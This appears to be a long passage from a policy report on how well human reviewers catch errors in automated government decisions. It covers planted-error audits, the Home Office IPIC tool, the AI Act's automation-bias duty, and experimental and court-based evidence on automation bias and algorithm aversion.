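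Planted errors would be valuable to a benefits agency even if they did not make reviewers more attentive, because the agency knows which cases are wrong and can measure how many its reviewers catch. Suppose it gave each of its 31 reviewers 100 faulty claims a year. At three minutes each, checking them would take the team 155 hours in total. A reviewer who caught 50 would have a true detection rate of roughly 40% to 60% on errors of that kind, and the estimate for the whole team would be much more precise.

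The agency would have to intercept the fictional claims before they produced any payments or letters. It would also learn only about the kinds of error it thought to plant. If reviewers learned to recognise the fictional claims, they would seem to catch more errors than they really do.

Using the scores for discipline can also make reviewers reject too much. A reviewer who fears missing a planted error can protect themselves by rejecting more decisions overall, which turns correct decisions into wrong ones. Huq's argument about "undue process" implies that this can easily do more damage than the errors they catch would have done. The agency should therefore count false alarms too.

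Planted errors can also be part of training. The EDPS and Sterz et al. both cite research in which people who saw a system fail during training became less prone to automation bias or better at spotting later errors. Green's review found that the bias could persist despite training, so such training probably reduces the bias without removing it.

Minimum review times are meant to prevent approvals that take a few seconds. The evidence behind them is about the harm from too little time. For example, the EDPS cites a 2017 aviation paper that argued that time pressure makes automation bias worse. That doesn't show a compulsory minimum helps, because a reviewer can open a file, look at something else and press the button when the timer runs out.

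Some cases also take longer to review than others. In the EDPS's example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. A daily limit on cases would probably work better than a fixed minimum time for each one, since reviewers could spend less time on easy cases and more on difficult ones.

### The Home Office tool and the effort of disagreeing

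If disagreeing with the software takes more work than agreeing, a busy official has a reason to agree. The best-known British example is Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a Home Office tool that recommends which immigration action a caseworker should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International examined training materials the department had disclosed and reported that officials must explain their decision if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. Booth (2024) reported in the Guardian article *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say* that campaigners feared the "robo-caseworker" would make it too easy to rubber-stamp life-changing decisions.

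The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a freedom of information request, records the Home Office's reply. The department told the regulator that IPIC applies business rules and is not a trained model. It said that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that the user guides encourage staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also said that it checks a random sample from its data and rules every year.

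None of this answers the complaint about written reasons. But accepting a recommendation may also take extra work, because the official still has to enter the action in the main casework system to carry it out. Whether the design favours acceptance depends on the total effort of each choice, including the awkwardness of justifying oneself. Outsiders can't easily judge this because the ICO allowed the Home Office to keep parts of the user guides secret.

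The two sides also disagree about what the tool does. Privacy International says the training materials refer to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme. The Home Office says IPIC only helps decide which case to work on next, not whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold information, not whether the tool complied with data protection law. Privacy International raised that question with the ICO in August 2025 in its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which covers IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring.

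California's parole agents face a similar imbalance when they depart from a recommended response. Having to account for a decision can make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that a reviewer may let a bad output stand if they must file a report after each override and doubt they can explain it well.

Simply abolishing the explanation would be a mistake, because the benefits agency can learn what is wrong with its software from the reasons for rejections. It could instead ask for a short reason for every acceptance and rejection. If that took one minute for each of a million claims, the agency would need about ten more staff. If it asked for reasons on only a random tenth of all decisions, it would need one.

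An agency could also test how much the imbalance matters by assigning cases at random to two equal groups of staff. One group would give reasons only when rejecting a recommendation, and the other would give reasons whether they accepted or rejected it. If the second group rejected more recommendations and was usually right to do so, the old design was letting errors through.

### Comparing decisions made with and without the tool

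Planted errors test individual reviewers, but they don't show how a tool changes an agency's ordinary decisions. To measure that, the law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho proposed "prospective benchmarking" in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020). When an agency adopts a tool, officials decide a random group of new cases without it and use it for the rest, and the agency compares the two groups.

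Because cases are assigned at random, a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the tool and not from the claimants. A comparison with last year's decisions would be much weaker evidence, since the economy, the law or the mix of claimants might have changed.

Suppose officials who see the software's recommendation follow it 95% of the time. In the cases the agency set aside, where it runs the software but hides the results, officials reach the same answer as the software only 80% of the time. The tool is therefore changing about 15% of decisions, which could be automation bias or an improvement. To find out, the agency can ask experienced officials to examine a sample of the cases in which the software and unaided officials disagreed, without telling them which answer came from the software.

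This would take a large agency little staff time. Setting aside 5,000 of a million claims would take 2,500 hours at 30 minutes each, which is less than two full-time staff work in a year, and would measure the 80% figure to within about one percentage point. It would also give officials regular practice at deciding claims from scratch, which Bainbridge thought operators needed. A council with 10,000 claims a year would have to set aside half of them for the same precision, so it would need to pool its results with other councils.

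The method could understate the tool's influence if officials who use the tool on most days carry habits learned from it into the cases they decide alone. Some claimants will also get a slower or worse decision because of a lottery. This may be acceptable for a benefit that the agency can backdate, but it is much harder to defend for detention.

The EDPS also recommends that outside auditors examine how heavily operators depend on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether their workplace encourages them to challenge the system. For critical decisions, it suggests adding a second reviewer, who can either see the first reviewer's answer or work independently at the same time. Independent review guards better against one reviewer influencing the other. If each catches half the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%, though the gain is smaller if both find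 the same errors hard to spot.

The EDPS also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers will sometimes be wrong, biased or self-interested. Agencies would justify each system in a detailed report, rotate the people who supervise it, make important decisions collectively and publish tests of how well the oversight works. Much of this resembles Green's institutional oversight. The EDPS similarly treats case review as one safeguard among several, and says that such review should never excuse the use of a defective system.

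### A legal duty to be aware of bias

The EDPS's guidance is advice and does not interpret the law, but the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this duty will be very hard to enforce.

A requirement of awareness is hard to enforce, partly because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to display a warning about automation bias and claim to have complied. They argue that the Act requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing shouldn't be enough. But a regulator would then have to show that bias occurred.

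One bad decision can't show that an official trusted the software too much, because an official who approved a wrongful refusal may have read the file carefully and made an honest mistake. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions, and re-creating the working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will mostly have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions staff received or time stamps that suggest inattention.

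It can also be unclear what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine hiring software whose provider promises that it will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. It selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men, which is unfair by the provider's own standard. The employer's overseer may still consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics like these. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to prove that the overseer accepted a wrong one because of the software. This problem is smaller for many benefit claims, where the amount due follows from the facts and the rules, but it remains when an official has to judge whether a disabled person can work.

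The duty concerning automation bias may also fall on the wrong organisation. The Act mentions this bias only in the provider's obligations, but the deployer controls workload, training and supervision, which all affect it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's general duty to appoint competent, supported overseers should cover awareness of automation bias. Their reading is plausible, but the Act does not state it explicitly.

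They are also wary of singling out one bias. A provider worried about liability could design software that constantly casts doubt on its own output, which might lead overseers to override good decisions. They propose that the technical standards being written to accompany the Act refer to current research on how people and AI interact, including the tendency to distrust algorithms that are more accurate than people. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with that research.

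Laux and Ruschemeier say testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but because of the cost, they doubt that legislators would demand it for every high-risk system. That doubt seems less justified for large public agencies, because prospective benchmarking would need few staff. An agency that ran it would also have the large number of decisions that a court needs. But an agency may prefer not to collect results that it expects a court to use against it, so the law would probably have to require the testing rather than just reward it.

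### The cost of a thorough review

The main objection is that a good review takes almost as long as making the decision, which removes most of the saving from automation.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases, or on answers they thought the AI might have misgraded because of weaknesses they understood. The workshops were small and recorded how people approached the work, so they don't show which approach caught the most errors.

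The usual reply is that people should review fewer cases and review them properly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a support tool could set aside clearly sound outputs and leave the rest to the overseer. In the formula for oversight hours, this approach lowers the share of decisions reviewed and raises the time spent on each review.

Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency spent 24 minutes on each claim in a selected tenth and ignored the rest. This would take 40,000 hours, or 25 staff, compared with 31 staff for a three-minute check of every claim. If 1% of the million decisions were wrong, there would be 10,000 errors. If the selected tenth contained half of them and reviewers caught 80% of the errors in it, they would correct 4,000. Reviewers doing the three-minute check would have to catch 40% of all errors to correct as many.

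But if the selection were no better than chance, the selected tenth would contain only 1,000 errors and reviewers would correct 800. Three-minute reviewers could match this by catching 8% of all errors. The reply therefore depends mostly on how well the agency chooses its cases, and a selection tool may miss the same errors as the software it screens. Reviewers should not choose the cases themselves either, because some participants in the workshops liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which are not necessarily the ones the AI got wrong.

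The EDPS would sample more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and make sure the sample covers different groups of people. It warns that people outside the sample may still suffer errors that nobody notices, and that checking after a decision takes effect may come too late. An agency can avoid checking too late by holding the selected claims until someone has reviewed them. But at least under the UK's draft guidance, it can't treat the remaining 90% as human decisions, so those claimants would still need a way to get human intervention afterwards.

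Selective review also makes little sense where every error is very serious. If every detention case needs a thorough review, for example, the agency will employ nearly as many people as before, and the software is worth having only if it helps them make better decisions than they would alone.

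## What experiments show about catching automated errors

The staffing examples above assumed that reviewers catch 50%, 40% or 5% of the errors they see. Experiments can measure this rate because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. On average, people in these experiments decide better with software's help than on their own, but the person and software together do worse than the better of the two alone.

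### The two rates that decide whether review helps

The number of errors a reviewer catches means little unless we also know how many correct decisions they change, because someone who rejected every output would catch every error.

Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 400 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects 200 and leaves 200. But if the same reviewer overturns 3% of the 9,600 correct decisions, that adds 288 errors, for a total of 488, which is more than the software made without review.

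The letters from Huq's condition for "undue process" give the general rule: e is the software's error rate, c the share of errors corrected and f the share of correct decisions overturned. After review, the share of decisions that is wrong is

e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)

This is lower than e only if c·e > f(1 − e). Dividing both sides by f·e gives

c/f > (1 − e)/e

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to change a wrong decision than a correct one. The right side is the number of correct decisions for each wrong one. In the example, the left side is about 17 and the right side is 24.

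| Share of decisions that are wrong | Correct decisions for each wrong one | Share of correct decisions at which a reviewer who catches half of the errors does no net good |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2.7 | 18.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 4% | 24 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

The condition also means that more than half of the reviewer's changes must be right. In the example, the reviewer changes 488 decisions (by coincidence, the same as the final number of errors), and only 200 of those changes, or 41%, are right. An agency can check this share fairly easily, without knowing the software's error rate, by having experienced staff decide a sample of the overridden cases again.

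If the 200 corrected errors were wrongful refusals and the 288 new ones were wrongful payments, review would still be worthwhile as long as a wrongful refusal did more than 1.44 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. This also holds only if changing a wrong decision makes it right, which isn't always true of a benefit amount.

### Students with an unreliable monitoring aid

Much of the research on automation bias goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could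 be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid gave a wrong instruction for six other events, and students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this well, since students estimated that it was about 81% reliable when it was 94% reliable.

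Benefits agencies face both problems. A fraud model can miss a fraudulent claim, as when the aid stayed silent, or flag a legitimate one, as when the aid gave the wrong instruction.

Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have had to fail on about a fifth of all events before students did better without it, though they would probably have trusted a worse aid less. The experiment is good evidence that people miss an aid's mistakes, but not that they would do better without one.

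Expertise may not help people much in catching automated errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which professional pilots received a false engine-fire alert during a simulated flight. Almost all of them shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. The pilots said afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. However, a pilot who suspects a fire has more reason to act before checking than a caseworker with a file.

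### Risk scores for defendants

Ben Green's doubts about human review draw partly on his own experiments. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 American online workers to predict whether defendants would be rearrested or miss court if released before trial. Each worker read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each one's risk from 0% to 100%. A randomly chosen group also saw a statistical model's risk score. Courts had released all these defendants, so Green and Chen knew whether each one was rearrested or missed court.

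The workers earned a bonus for accuracy. Each prediction scored

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. A worker who gave a 50% risk to someone who kept to the terms scored 0.75, and one who said 0% scored 1. Under this formula, workers maximise their expected bonus by reporting what they really think.

Workers who saw the model's score still predicted less accurately than the model did. They also couldn't tell when to rely on it. Their opinions of its accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to do.

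The score also affected predictions differently by race. Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people's predictions towards it. If people predicted a 30% risk on average without the score and 40% with it, and the model predicted 50%, the score's influence was one half. When the score was higher than the risk people predicted without it, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Workers were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score when the defendant was Black. Both effects come from how people used the score, so an audit of the model alone would not have found them.

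Given one defendant who broke the terms and one who didn't, the model ranked the pair correctly about 67% of the time, which is similar to the tools that American courts use. That left plenty of errors to catch, but the workers had little extra information to catch them with, since they saw the same five facts as the model, plus race and gender. This supports the argument against having reviewers second-guess a prediction using the same data, but it is weak evidence about officials who can phone the claimant.

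A second experiment added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the score. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen report that people predicted more accurately with almost every version than without a score. But no version enabled people to judge the score's accuracy, or to rely on it more when it performed well.

Better predictions may not lead to better decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) found that seeing risk scores made participants more averse to risk and reduced government aid by 8.3% in a task about loans. An agency that measured only accuracy would miss this drop in aid.

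### What 106 experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out how common these results are. Each experiment had measured how people performed alone, how the AI performed alone and how the two performed together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

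People working with AI did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of 0.23. This second gap was 0.27 for tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a benefits reviewer does.

The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, combining them beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy, two of which came out as follows:

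| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

This is a problem for review in practice, because agencies have most reason to automate where software does better than their staff. If the same pattern holds in government, reviewers at those agencies would make the software's decisions substantially worse. But if the law doesn't allow the software to decide alone, review should be compared with officials working without software, and in these experiments people using an AI that was better than them at the task beat people alone by 0.74.

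Results varied enormously around the averages, almost entirely because of real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Researchers also chose the tasks and mostly ran them on platforms they had built themselves. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task in advance so that people and AI did different parts. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to support any conclusion.

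### Advice that matches a prejudice

Reviewers who follow advice selectively can do harm even if they catch a fair number of errors. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in three Dutch experiments, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's future performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

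People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no automation bias. But this comparison would show no automation bias even if people usually followed mistaken advice, as long as they did so equally often for the algorithm and the expert.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is called selective adherence, and it occurred as much with the expert's advice as with the algorithm's.

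The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If that's right, the effect might fade as people forget the scandal. It's also possible that civil servants who knew what the study was about were careful to give acceptable answers.

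Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers who act this way would reject some bad recommendations, but also good ones that might have corrected a prejudice.

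### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment with professionals, which took place in three stages in 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The professionals made their choices online for modest payments, although the EDPS, which cites the experiment as evidence about overseers' motives, calls it a field experiment.

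First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much to return to the lender.

The researchers then trained AI tools to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" tools used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" tools also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

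Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without a tool, 474 to use a fair tool and 477 to use a generic one. Participants with a tool saw its overall grade for each applicant and its grade for each characteristic, so those using the generic tool could see that it gave male applicants credit for being men. The researchers also told them that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate, while they told those using the fair tool that relying on it would ensure they did not.

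The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by always following either tool. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject software's advice even when it is good.

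Despite this, the tools changed who got chosen. Professionals without a tool favoured women and Germans. With the fair tool, the bias against men disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic tool, the gender bias reversed to disadvantage women, and Italians did badly too. A weak influence that pushes every decision in the same direction can produce discrimination across a whole group, even if each reviewer rejects a lot of the advice. To prevent this, reviewers would have needed to reject advice because it was discriminatory, which they mostly didn't do.

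Their own prejudices also mattered, about as much with a tool as without one. This is some evidence that software doesn't give officials cover to discriminate more than they already do, but it also suggests that a fair tool may not stop them.

The payments may explain part of the result, because the professionals earned more if they picked a better performer. The generic tools were more accurate than the fair ones (about 91% against 85%) because gender and nationality did help to predict performance in this group of applicants. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants said that in their jobs, too, they represented their employer's view and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool, and complained that they never found out whether they or the tool had been right.

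The study measured discrimination rather than errors, so it can't supply values for c and f. The professionals also knew only six things about each applicant and could not ask for more. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight isn't enough, and that organisations should monitor outcomes and show decision-makers data on their own performance. The experiment supports the conclusion about individual oversight, at least for reviewers who work under similar conditions, but it did not test the recommendations for organisations.

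### Why rare errors are harder to spot

Even an attentive reviewer would have more trouble catching errors when they are rare. Suppose an oddity, such as an income that doesn't match last year's, appears in 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones. If 27% of all decisions are wrong, a decision with the oddity is wrong 86% of the time, and the reviewer should probably change it. If 4% are wrong, that falls to 40%. If 1% are wrong, it falls to 14%, and a reviewer who changed every decision with the oddity would correct 80 errors per 10,000 decisions and create 495. As the software improved, a sensible reviewer would therefore want stronger evidence before changing a decision, and would let through a larger share of the remaining errors.

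Real reviewers also lose the alertness and practice that Bainbridge worried about. Even a reviewer who opens the file may look at the contradictory document without taking it in.

Laboratory results are hard to apply to good software. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, a volunteer who judged 25 cases would usually see no errors, so researchers tend to use worse software or plant more mistakes. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12% of events, and the AI in the bird task was wrong 27% of the time.

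The bird task shows how much difference this makes. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. They could have done this by correcting 70% of the errors and spoiling 2.6% of the correct answers, for example. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, those same rates would increase the errors in 10,000 decisions from 100 to about 288. In practice, people would probably learn to trust the better software, so they would spoil fewer correct answers but also catch fewer errors.

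### Whether officials would do better than volunteers

There are good reasons to expect officials to catch more errors than participants in experiments do. The online workers in *Disparate Interactions* had no legal training and typically spent about 12 minutes on the whole task, for around $3.50. A judge has experience, hears from lawyers and may have to defend the decision on appeal. Officials can also often get information that the software lacks, which experiments usually don't allow.

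But officials also have backlogs and managers, and they may have used the same tool for years. A volunteer doing a new task for a bonus might well pay closer attention than a caseworker on the 150th claim of the day.

The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. The Dutch civil servants did better than members of the public in one respect, but they were tested just after a scandal. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had relevant jobs, and more than half often used decision-support software at work, yet they did no better with a tool than without one. Job title probably matters less than whether the reviewer is better than the software at the particular task, as people were with birds.

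### Too much trust or too little

Skitka's students followed the software too much, while the European professionals followed it too little. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because over-reliance and under-reliance are separate rates and one reviewer can have both problems. Over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs) is high when c is low, and under-reliance (rejecting correct ones) is high when f is high. In the example with 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who accepts 70% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones would correct 120 errors and add 960.

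Researchers also measure trust in different ways. Skitka compared the aid's instructions with gauges that were always right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human expert. Gaudeul and colleagues compared people's choices with what they would have earned by following the tool every time. The same reviewer could trust a tool too much by the first measure, no more than a human expert by the second, and too little by the third.

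The tasks also differ. Skitka's students were busy with a joystick and had no opinion of their own about a gauge, so accepting the prompt saved effort. Someone choosing between two job applicants usually has an opinion before looking at the grade. *‘Just like I thought’* explains that theories of automation bias predict officials will neglect evidence from outside the computer, while theories of confirmation bias predict they will stick with the conclusion they prefer. Automation bias seems more likely when people are monitoring something, and confirmation bias when they are judging someone. A benefits office does both kinds of work, so its reviewers might miss claims the software failed to flag and also dismiss flags they disagree with.

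### Language models and caseworkers

None of the experiments with officials described above used a language model, and there is little evidence on how well caseworkers catch such a model's mistakes. Most of the relevant work tests the model itself. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used Llama 3.1, a language model the agency could run on its own computers, to find casenotes relevant to the goals in a family's service plan, and compared its answers with their own labels.

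The tools could help show whether a case was progressing, but they failed to detect changes that take a social worker's judgement to recognise, which is where staff would most have wanted help. An agency can learn from this what kind of errors to expect, but not whether a caseworker who read the output would notice them.

Older experiments give conflicting hints about how well caseworkers would catch a language model's errors. A summary that leaves out a violent incident is like the automated aid in Skitka's experiment that gave no alert, because the caseworker can discover the omission only by reading the file the summary was meant to replace. A false statement in a draft may be easier to catch than a bad risk score, because the caseworker can check it against the source document. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results for tasks where people created something than for tasks where they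 chose between options, but the gain (0.19) was not statistically significant and came from only 34 results. Their experiments also ended in mid-2023. Language models have improved so much since then that they probably outperform the reviewer on more tasks, and adding a person tended to make results worse on tasks where the machine was already better.

A direct test would give some caseworkers the file alone and others the file with a summary, and plant known omissions in some of the summaries. It would record the time each person took, the errors they caught, and the correct statements they changed. If 4% of the summaries had an omission that mattered, 50 caseworkers reading 50 summaries each would see about 100 omissions, enough to estimate the catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points, provided the caseworkers didn't differ too much from one another.

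## What courts, child welfare, job centres and police records show

Researchers who study a real court or welfare office usually can't tell which of an algorithm's outputs are wrong, partly because an official's decision can hide the evidence. Studies that get around this problem have mixed results. In one American city, most judges made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm. Child protection workers in two American counties used algorithms well, though they didn't follow the scores closely.

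### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and police later rearrest 140 of those released. If each rearrest counts as a mistake, the judge made at least 140. But nobody observes what the other 300 would have done if released, so the number of people detained unnecessarily could be anything from zero to 300. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes are recorded.

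The same problem makes algorithms look better than they are. Two defendants may have identical criminal records, but an employer vouches for one in court and the other has threatened a witness. If the judge releases only the first, a model that learns from released defendants will underestimate the risk of the second. Researchers who assume that both would have behaved alike would credit the algorithm for a release the judge was right to refuse.

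Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Courts there assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more defendants than others. The researchers started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because they knew how these people had behaved. They had an algorithm choose the riskiest of them to detain until it matched a stricter judge's detention rate, and it chose better than the stricter judge had. In a simulation of the whole system, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

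The study is good evidence that judges make avoidable errors, but it can't show what they would do with a good score, because none of them saw the algorithm's predictions.

### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations and could override them. The judges were making pretrial release decisions in a US city, and the data start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random.

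The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to especially striking events. A court that compared each judge with the algorithm could send doubtful cases to the better judges, though it would need many decisions from each to distinguish skill from luck.

Judges may also override a score for reasons unrelated to prediction. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) examines Virginia, which began giving sentencing judges risk scores in the early 2000s. Judges lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

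Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they tended to get high scores, but judges were lenient with them because courts have long treated young people as less blameworthy. A study that counts such sentences as failed predictions makes judges look worse at prediction than they are. This objection applies less to the New York study, because the law there required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

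*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared cases just before and just after Travis County, Texas, adopted a risk score overnight. Releases without a money bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. An agency that evaluated a tool only in its first month could badly misjudge its long-term effect.

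Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame if a release goes wrong when an algorithm recommended it. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, since the software takes some of the blame for the human. A judge with this motive would follow lenient advice more often whether or not it was accurate.

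### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk score helps a court. At a person's first hearing, a court official called a commissioner either releases them on a "signature bond", which requires no payment, or sets cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of cases. The PSA uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.

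Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. They also calculated what the PSA would have recommended in the cases where the judge didn't see it.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
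| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the PSA somewhat more often after seeing it, but still rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail.

Random assignment allows a fair comparison despite the selective-labels problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 750, of whom 190 commit a new crime and 560 do not. With the score, the judge releases 740, of whom 185 commit a new crime and 555 do not. Because defendants were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. The score must therefore have led the judge to set bail for five more people who would have offended and five more who would not. The judge's total number of errors is still unknown, but it is the same in both groups.

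In the real data, seeing the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The analysis also gave no sign that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override.

The PSA never decided alone in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could work out limits on how well it would have done. When the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, the researchers could see from the records what that person did. The only relevant outcomes missing were those of the few people whom the PSA would have released but the judge did not.

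On its own, the PSA would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on substantially more people than the judge did. For new crimes, the judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary bail order does at least 1.78 times as much harm as releasing someone who then offends. In the longer 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and the data did not show the PSA to be better at any value they tested.

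Ben-Michael and colleagues also had the language model Llama 3 decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs, and it too was harsher than the judge. This result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, or about what a model could do with the full case file.

These results don't contradict the New York study, because the algorithms were different. The New York researchers built a machine-learning model from hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the PSA adds up a few weighted factors. The interim data also cover one judge, who may have been unusually good.

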